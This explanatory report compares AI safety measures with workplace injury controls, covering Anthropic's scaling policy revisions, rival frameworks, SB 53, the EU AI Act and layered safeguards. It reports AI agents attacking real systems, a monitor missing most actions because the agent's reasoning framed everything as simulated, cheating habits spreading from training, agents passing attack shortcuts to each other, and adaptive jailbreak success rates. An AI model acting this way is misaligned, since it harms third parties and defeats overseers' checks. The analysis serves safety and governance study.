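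These results are more favourable to administrative controls than the injury studies were. A clear order to an agent can have a large effect and takes almost no effort, provided that someone thinks to give it. But the effect fades quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one more turn and in 40% after three. Its real run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so by the end a rule given at the start would have been far back in its context.

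Software could repeat the limits before every action, so at least nobody would have to remember to do it. The experiment covered gaps of no more than three turns, so it didn't test whether constant repetition would keep working through a long task.

The difference between answers and conduct also makes quizzes, a common check on compliance, less reliable. A good score after a safety course shows that a worker understood the rule, but not that they will follow it. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

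UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### Training that staff found inconvenient

Anthropic has identified one of its own decisions that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on tasks with a real obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure without trying to get around it. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

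Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. The people who chose the version had evidence and compared the options, but the tests were too imprecise to show the danger, while the inconvenience of the safer version was obvious to everyone who used it.

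Newer models take severely harmful actions less often in simulated exercises with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The program that created these exercises was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

### Supervisors that accept excuses

People can't read everything that AI agents write, so companies use other models to supervise the agents. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the summer's incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

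Removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor flagged the incident with the internal research model only because the model had acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. A company could run reviews both with and without the reasoning and investigate when either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. Factory inspectors similarly listen to the supervisor's explanation and also look at the machine.

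### Shortcuts that spread

A model that learns to cheat on training tasks can carry the habit into other work. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model had no honest way to complete its task, and other agents had left notes on a message board explaining how to carry out the attack. It attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so.

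Reviewing training tasks is an important safety procedure. If staff wrongly dismiss a warning about a faulty task, the model may learn from that task to break rules elsewhere.

Agents can also pass shortcuts to each other, as happened in the British incident. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. UK AISI had treated the runs as separate, but the open internet connected them.

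### The dismissals at OpenAI

Many of these procedures depend on employees who notice a problem and feel safe raising it. In the most prominent recent dispute about this, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

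The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

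OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such policies, because research know-how can leak in a short conversation and ignoring breaches by trusted staff would weaken the company's security. The researchers' concern is also legitimate, because an outside evaluator can correct a company's view of its own risks only if employees can speak frankly to it. Both accounts could be partly true if the three researchers shared something a policy prohibited while doing work the company had asked them to do. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what they shared, what the policy said about it, and how OpenAI had treated colleagues who did the same.

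Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from contacting evaluators. Employees who can't tell permitted contact from a breach of trust have a good reason to avoid contact altogether. Staff apparently reported fewer work injuries in the American hospitals that began charging each unit for them, even though nobody had forbidden reporting.

Clear permission in advance would reduce this uncertainty. For the investigation of its four test incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to employees and lets them share confidential information. Employees who answer METR's questions under the agreement do not have to guess whether doing so is a breach. The agreement protects only conversations about this investigation, not dissent in general, and it runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

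## Written promises to hold back, test and disclose

Executives can waive most of the procedures their staff have to follow, but a safety framework should bind executives too. In it, the company announces in advance what it will do when its models become dangerous, so that employees, customers and journalists can object if it does something else. The framework is an unusual administrative control because the people it restrains also write it, interpret it and can amend it.

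Such a promise is tested only when it is hard to keep. The owner of the print shop can promise to stop the press whenever the extraction hood fails, but nobody knows whether the owner will do it until the hood fails during a large order. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of this kind, and the company has published every version since 2023, so it offers the longest record of what happens to a promise as it becomes harder to keep.

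### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version took its structure from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, calls this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

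Anthropic also promised not to release a model that needed ASL-3 until thorough testing by experts had found no risk of catastrophe, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It described its most immediate commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

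In a footnote, Anthropic said it measured the danger of a model against a world without other advanced AI, so a rival's dangerous model would not make one of Anthropic's own acceptable. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes one exception. The company could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

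### Revisions before the promise came due

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several small failures. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one subject were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that none of this had created much risk. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed margin, because nobody knew how to measure it with confidence.

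These were sensible corrections, and few companies would have disclosed the list voluntarily. But in both cases the company made its rule and practice match partly by changing the rule.

Anthropic later made two changes to its central promises. The second version of its policy widened the exception for rivals. By May 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In March 2025, the company also withdrew its promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. By then it had described some capabilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves. Less than two months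 after withdrawing the promise, it released its first model protected with ASL-3 safeguards.

That release is the best evidence that a framework can work, because an administrative control produced an engineering control. Anthropic says it developed its classifier guards because it needed to comply with ASL-3. This is the company's own account, but the timing supports it, since the guards went into service with the first model that required them.

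However, Anthropic also says that it could introduce ASL-3 at reasonable cost. Under the policy in force at the time, if the company could not meet the standard or find an equally good temporary measure, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and stop training comparable models until their security was adequate. Because the safeguards were ready, the episode did not show whether Anthropic would have taken these steps.

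### What version 3.0 turned into goals

Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It kept its existing protections and removed most of its promises about stronger ones. The table compares the first version, the last version before the rewrite and version 3.4.

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Pause training, withdraw the model or delete weights if nothing else is adequate | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
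| Rivals' conduct | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May justify lower safeguards | Determines whether the strictest safeguards bind Anthropic at all |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Defined one level ahead | ASL-4 required, but not yet defined | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Reports on risk | Public accounts of individual models | Summaries of tests and safeguards at release | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

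Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the danger. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it goes ahead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to establish either condition from outside a rival's laboratory. The most likely case is a close race in which some competitors are careless, and the policy doesn't require a delay in that case, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one.

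The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old promises. It calls the entries public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its own progress.

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem, which it also cites for weight security. A company that stopped for a year to build better safeguards would lose customers, researchers and influence over regulation, while less careful developers carried on. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

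It gave three further reasons. First, governments had acted slowly, and politics had turned towards competitiveness. Second, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Third, the thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. In biology, for instance, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends, which makes it difficult to apply a promise to stop at a threshold.

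Vague thresholds are also easier to change. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant because other factors slow it down. Its explanation, that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, is reasonable. But the same threshold determines when an outside review becomes compulsory and when the two remaining duties to delay apply.

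### Candour or a broken promise

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewrite and ended with a mildly positive one. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which in its own view would mean falling behind and losing the ability to do safety research. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its models added. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something else. They prefer the third option and had never thought a pause likely.

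Williams and Freund also argue that if crossing a threshold triggers very expensive duties, a company has a motive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. Removing the duties removes that motive, so the company's reports may become more honest. Anthropic's new risk reports cover some models used only inside the company and explain why it decided to proceed. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way.

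In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. He objects that people relied on the promise, though he doesn't ask Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told him that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. At least one senior researcher scorned critics who publicly doubted this. Anthropic gained goodwill and recruits from the impression that the policy was binding, and did little to correct it.

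Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly concedes this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence of the change, he points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said so, but that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old text. The public lost only false reassurance if Anthropic would never have paused, but it lost a real though unreliable safeguard if there was a fair chance that embarrassment would have forced a pause. The evidence somewhat favours the view that Anthropic would never have paused, because it had already changed the policy several times as its models approached the thresholds.

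But the case for candour rests on comparing the rewrite with a pledge that the company couldn't keep, and there were other promises it could have kept. Williams and Freund themselves suggest a minimum staff or budget for the safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. An outsider could check either one, and neither depends on what competitors do.

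thezvi also worries about the effect on everyone else. At least eleven companies have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. If the company best known for safety says that it cannot bind itself alone, its competitors have a ready excuse, and a government trying to negotiate limits has less reason to believe any company's word.

### What became of the public goals

By October 2026, eight months of results were available. The table shows the main goals that had deadlines, except the review of data retention.

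| Goal | First deadline | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects announced on 2 April |
| Complete the first phase of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
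| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution, the published principles for its behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Outperform bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Achieved early |
| Keep and analyse records of all critical development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |

This is a respectable record, and the explanations are unusually detailed. Anthropic postponed the secure environment to move people to more urgent security work. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had done little on the physical security in the original goal. The goal seems to have helped the company learn something new.

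The retired goal is less reassuring. Anthropic had planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, including on models it had deliberately made misbehave, but says it did less of this than it intended. It had also planned to check its training data regularly against the Constitution, but staff stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That result could mean either that the existing reviews were thorough or that the new check was not sensitive enough. Planting a few violations in the data would have shown which.

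Missing any of these goals would not delay a release. Anthropic sets them, grades them and can retire them, so they are useful mainly as a record of where the company directs its effort. But it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it, and readers can check for changes in its archive of former goals, which keeps the original wording.

### How rivals can lower the bar

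Anthropic's competitors make similar allowances for each other, but they have built them in differently.

When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). In announcing the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The commitment to acknowledge the adjustment publicly is the most valuable of these conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has fulfilled it.

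Google DeepMind makes the comparison part of its ordinary decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, allows the release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability for misuse if safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. In judging this, the company considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Security for model weights may also fall short of the recommended level if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

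This is the hardest of the three arrangements for an outsider to monitor. The comparison is one of several considerations in an internal judgement, so outsiders can't easily tell when it decided the outcome. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, says that external accountability remains limited but that the recommended security for models open to misuse has improved. It is now higher than RAND's level 2, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

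The reasoning about added risk is sound when one company uses it, but it becomes dangerous when several do. Suppose three companies each have a model that could help someone make a weapon, and any one of the models would be enough. If two are already on sale without safeguards, releasing the third adds almost no risk. But each company can say this about the other two, so all three releases look nearly harmless even though together they create the entire danger. Anthropic ruled out this argument in its 2023 footnote.

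The current policy permits the argument but makes it harder to use discreetly. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, not just two executives. If Anthropic also considers industry-wide risk high, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to get governments to act.

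### Pauses that no pledge required

The two companies with the most detailed records both held something back in 2026. OpenAI slowed down in August, and Anthropic paused releases in November, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also stopped many research tasks until staff could move them to better isolated systems, at what it called great cost. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

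OpenAI attributed the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face by its own models and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. So a written threshold had some influence, though it did not require the pause. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be at that level, the company extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

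The written rules lagged behind the practice, however. OpenAI had expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before it had a Critical model, but on 18 August the update was still a plan. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The framework had described only the kinds of safeguard the company expected to need.

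These pauses weaken the view that no company will ever give up time or money for safety unless a law requires it. thezvi promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether a delay to some launches qualifies depends on how long it lasts. But the pauses suggest that the old pledges mattered less than visible trouble did. A safety framework was supposed to make the companies act before such trouble, but they acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems and their own tests had given bad results.

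### What the scorecards measure

Two studies have graded many companies at once. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had made a set of promises in 2023. They turned the promises into 30 indicators, each a specific action a company could show it had taken, and looked for public evidence of each one.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 disclosed nothing and scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

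The study scores disclosure, so a company that secures its weights very well but discloses nothing gets the same zero as one with no security. Companies have good reasons to withhold details about weight security in particular. The scores are better evidence about accountability. Eleven companies had made a public promise but given the public no way to check it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues graded the written safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the top scorer could have gained only 17 of its missing 65 percentage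 points by copying its competitors.

Part of this gap may reflect a demanding standard. AI companies cannot yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe the way an aircraft maker estimates the chance of engine failure, so nearly all of them will fail a criterion that requires a numerical limit on acceptable risk. But companies also commonly failed to state clearly the capability at which they would stop development, which they could decide without any new science.

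Neither method can detect when a company is breaking a promise it believes it is keeping. In 2025, for example, a grader would have given Anthropic credit for classifiers that were not running on its contractors' conversations. Finding such a failure requires someone who has access to the systems and a wider mandate than Anthropic's annual review of procedure has.

### Promises made together

If the trouble with a promise is that competitors haven't made it, they can all make it together. The voluntary pacts of 2026, which include a joint commitment at the White House in September and the Dumfries House Principles, attempt this. The industry also plans its own standards body.

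A shared promise answers the collective action argument only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it. Otherwise, a careful company still has to fear that it is slowing down alone. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits it to matching careful competitors only once it has strong evidence about all of them. Nobody currently supplies such evidence. In the policy, Anthropic suggests that standards organisations and auditors could review companies' safety arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary means until governments take over.

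An industry body could do that job if it had access to unpublished evidence, publicly named companies that fell short, and had funding that those companies could not cut off. If it only issues guidance and offers help, it will resemble the consultations in the Ontario trial, which did not reduce injuries. Making promises jointly and in public may not be enough either, since most of the companies that made the White House promises of 2023 disclosed nothing about weight security.

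### Duties that carry penalties

California and the European Union have turned parts of these frameworks into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its main duties to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act puts additional duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

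| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents; publish reasons for major changes | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | European Commission |
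| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalty is a weak financial deterrent. A single fine could be no more than $1 million, a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model, whereas the European maximum for a company with $30 billion in annual sales is $900 million. Californian fines for several violations could add up, and a court finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would embarrass it more than the fine would.

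SB 53 makes the promises in a large developer's own framework legally binding. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. It can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise that is not in the legal document is harder to punish. Companies have begun to separate their legal compliance documents from their broader safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remains a separate document. Anthropic also has a compliance framework apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. There are innocent reasons for the separation, since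 the laws and the policies define catastrophic risk differently, but it tends to leave the most ambitious promises in the document with weaker legal backing.

The European law depends less on what companies choose to write, because it requires them to reduce systemic risk whether or not they have promised to. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to demonstrate compliance another way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable.

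That is close to the pledge Anthropic removed from its own policy seven months later. The company still defines what counts as acceptable, so a lenient definition could make the rule meaningless. But the decision is no longer entirely the company's, because the Commission can demand documents, test the model and order the company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

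Both laws are too new to measure their effect on safety, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers of these models for only four months. The injury studies give some reason to expect more from the European approach, since the American law that required safer needles did better than the one that required a procedure. SB 53 mainly requires companies to write and follow procedures, while the AI Act requires them to reduce the risk and lets a regulator decide whether they have reduced it enough.

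## Whether the ranking holds when the hazard adapts

To decide whether a company has reduced a risk enough, a regulator must estimate how often its safeguards will fail. The injury studies offer limited help, because nearly all of them concern hazards that do not respond to protection, such as saws. But people who want to misuse a model look for gaps in its safeguards, and a capable model with a task to finish may do so too, as some did in the test incidents of 2026.

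### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) gives the formula: the frequency of an accident equals the frequency of the event that could start it, multiplied by each layer's probability of failure on demand. For misuse of a model with three safeguards, this becomes:

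expected harms = attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a weapon. In this invented example, refusal training fails against 10% of them, the classifier guard fails against 1%, and staff close the account too late in half of the remaining cases.

| People still able to do harm | If the layers fail independently | If beating the first layer helps to beat the second |
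|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After refusal training | 100 | 100 |
| After the classifier guard | 1 | 50 |
| After account review | 0.5 | 25 |

In the last column, anyone who gets past the refusal training also gets past the guard half the time, perhaps because the same disguise works on both. Expected harms rise from 0.5 to 25 a year.

A company that tests each layer separately could easily miss this. If 50 of the 1,000 people beat both layers, the guard's true failure rate is at least 5%, so a test that produced 1% must have used weaker attacks. Even if the 1% figure were correct, the ten people who beat the guard could all be among the 100 who beat the refusal training, which would make expected harms 5 instead of 0.5.

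*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that LOPA requires layers that are independent of each other and of the initiating event. Otherwise, engineers need other methods, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Independence from the initiating event is especially hard to achieve when that event is an attack, because the attacker plans it with the layers in mind. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) adapts the LOPA formula to plants that hackers might target. It uses the joint probability that a plant's ordinary controls and emergency shutdown system both fail, instead of multiplying their separate failure probabilities.

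### Safeguards that fail together

The tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries at once, because too many of the backups were within its reach. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example of a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several layers of protection.

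AI safeguards that work in the same way can share a weakness. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards on 560 actions proposed by AI agents, all of which should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, as in the invented example. Pairing a judge with fixed rules that search the text for dangerous patterns worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

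This suggests that a company gains more from adding a second kind of mechanism than from adding another good example of the first kind. Improving one layer may not even improve the whole system. When Yang gave the rules an extra set of patterns, they missed 20% fewer actions, but a system that already had three AI judges caught no more than before.

Yang's results do not cover attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set from a field they were not written for, even though no one was trying to evade them.

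Buying the second judge from another company may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and that this affects models that judge other models. Forecasting differs from screening, but overlapping training text is a likely cause of shared errors in both.

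According to *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for AI safeguards, adding layers also cannot guarantee a failure rate below the share of cases in which a common cause defeats them all. If one attempt in 100 uses a disguise that no language model recognises, those attempts will succeed whether the company has three model-based safeguards or thirty.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to methods of making a model itself behave well. They check seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The methods that are easy to adopt, including the human and AI feedback that companies use in refusal training, share almost all their weaknesses. The analysis is exploratory and rests on argument more than experiment, but it gives a reason not to count several rounds of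 similar training as separate layers.

### Attackers who try again

A person with a chatbot account can make 200 attempts in a few days. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, as Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) found in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested defences on two small open models, using a third model as an attacker that could rewrite its request up to ten times. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against one of the two small models.

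| Defence | Fixed set of attacks | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder added to each request | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Request marked as data, not instructions | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% |

If each of ten attempts had an independent 34% chance of success, 98% of the requests to the undefended model would have succeeded. Only 74.3% did, so some requests evidently kept failing when repeated. The fixed test still greatly overstated the protection. The order of the defences stayed the same on this model, but the fixed test put two of them in the wrong order on the other model.

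Most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the model's replies. An attacker that never saw those replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests against the strongest defence. Hiding information from this attacker would therefore have done little to stop it.

Attackers can also tailor an attack to a particular safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on small open models. One, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, separated harmful from harmless requests well in ordinary tests. It blocked none of the attacks, because the attacking program had adjusted each request until the detector scored it as harmless. A classifier guard did much better, reducing one attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19% of the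 time.

A safeguard's probability of failure therefore differs for each attacker, and a company can measure it only for the attackers it thinks to test. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that, in every comparison precise enough to tell, combining rates measured one safeguard at a time made the whole set look stronger than it was. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

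The chance of a success also depends on the number of attempts, which rules can reduce. For the attacker with 200 attempts, halving the guard's failure rate to 0.5% lowers that chance from 87% to 63%. Keeping the failure rate at 1% but closing the account after 20 attempts lowers it to 18%. An ordinary administrative control would then reduce the risk more than a considerable technical improvement, but only if the attacker cannot open new accounts.

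### What adaptation does to each tier

| Tier | How an attacker or a capable model can respond | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Supply the missing knowledge from elsewhere | The model has nothing to unlock, however often someone tries |
| Substitution | Switch to another company's more dangerous model | A successful attack on the safer model does less harm |
| Engineering controls | Search for a gap, then reuse it | Strong if the barrier closes a route, less certain if it has to recognise danger |
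| Administrative controls | Lie, change identity or persuade the reviewer | Staff can limit attempts and may notice something new |
| Personal protective equipment | Choose a target that does not have it | Those who have it stay protected if the company's safeguards fail |

Adaptation makes the most difference in the engineering tier, which includes two kinds of barrier that behave alike around a saw but differently around a hazard that adapts. A classifier guard has to recognise dangerous requests, which an attacker can disguise. A test computer with no network connection blocks new attacks as well as familiar ones, because it doesn't have to recognise them. A skilled model can still find flaws in the isolation, but this is harder than finding a convincing wording.

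A hazard can also adapt without an attacker. Companies could train away signs of deception using tools that read a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai warn that such training may instead teach the model to deceive more effectively. A developer that trains a model against its own detector may therefore weaken the detector, a problem that does not arise when a guard is fitted to a saw.

In a few of the injury studies, the hazard is a person, who can adapt to the controls. Dyreborg and colleagues include a randomised trial by Peek and colleagues, in which businesses received advice on preventing crime through changes to their premises, procedures and behaviour. The odds ratio was 0.88 (0.67–1.17), so the trial did not establish a benefit. A study by Briggs and colleagues of "supermax" prisons, which isolate inmates behind formidable barriers, had mixed results for officers' safety. Both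 results are compatible with barriers being less effective against people who respond to them. But the evidence is thin, and the trial's small effect could also be due to businesses choosing which advice to follow.

### Copies, updates and rare disasters

All copies of a model have the same flaws, unlike the machines in a factory. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A company that asks a second copy of a model to review the first copy's work therefore learns much less than it would from an independent reviewer.

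Removing a guard from a press takes tools and affects one machine, whereas staff can change a software barrier for every user in minutes. That helps them repair weaknesses, but it also means the safeguard in use may not be the one the company tested. Yang requested a particular version of an AI judge and received a different one for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a line in each request's technical record. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company can also upgrade its model overnight while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old one.

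Another difference is that injury researchers have needlesticks to count, while Carlucci and colleagues put the number of catastrophic losses of control of AI so far at zero. That record is weak evidence of safety, because ten years without a disaster are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about 0.3 a year, or one every three or four years. To show that a guard fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure, all of them as good as a real attacker's. The case for a particular AI safeguard therefore has to rest more on understanding how it works than the case for a safer needle does.

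### Accidents in which every part works

A more basic objection comes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the engineering study of accidents in complex systems. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system of machines, people and institutions, so making each part reliable is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. If so, ranking individual measures could direct attention to the wrong thing.

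*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) illustrates this with a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which neither a Tesla's Autopilot nor its driver braked for a truck crossing the road. The driver was meant to be a second layer of protection behind the automation. American investigators found that the design of the automation let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, so the first layer had weakened the second. Multiplying the software's failure rate by that of an alert driver would therefore have underestimated the chance of both failing together.

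Leveson's method for finding such problems is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask whether each control action could cause harm if it is not taken, if it is taken, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too briefly. Finally, they look for possible causes of each harmful case.

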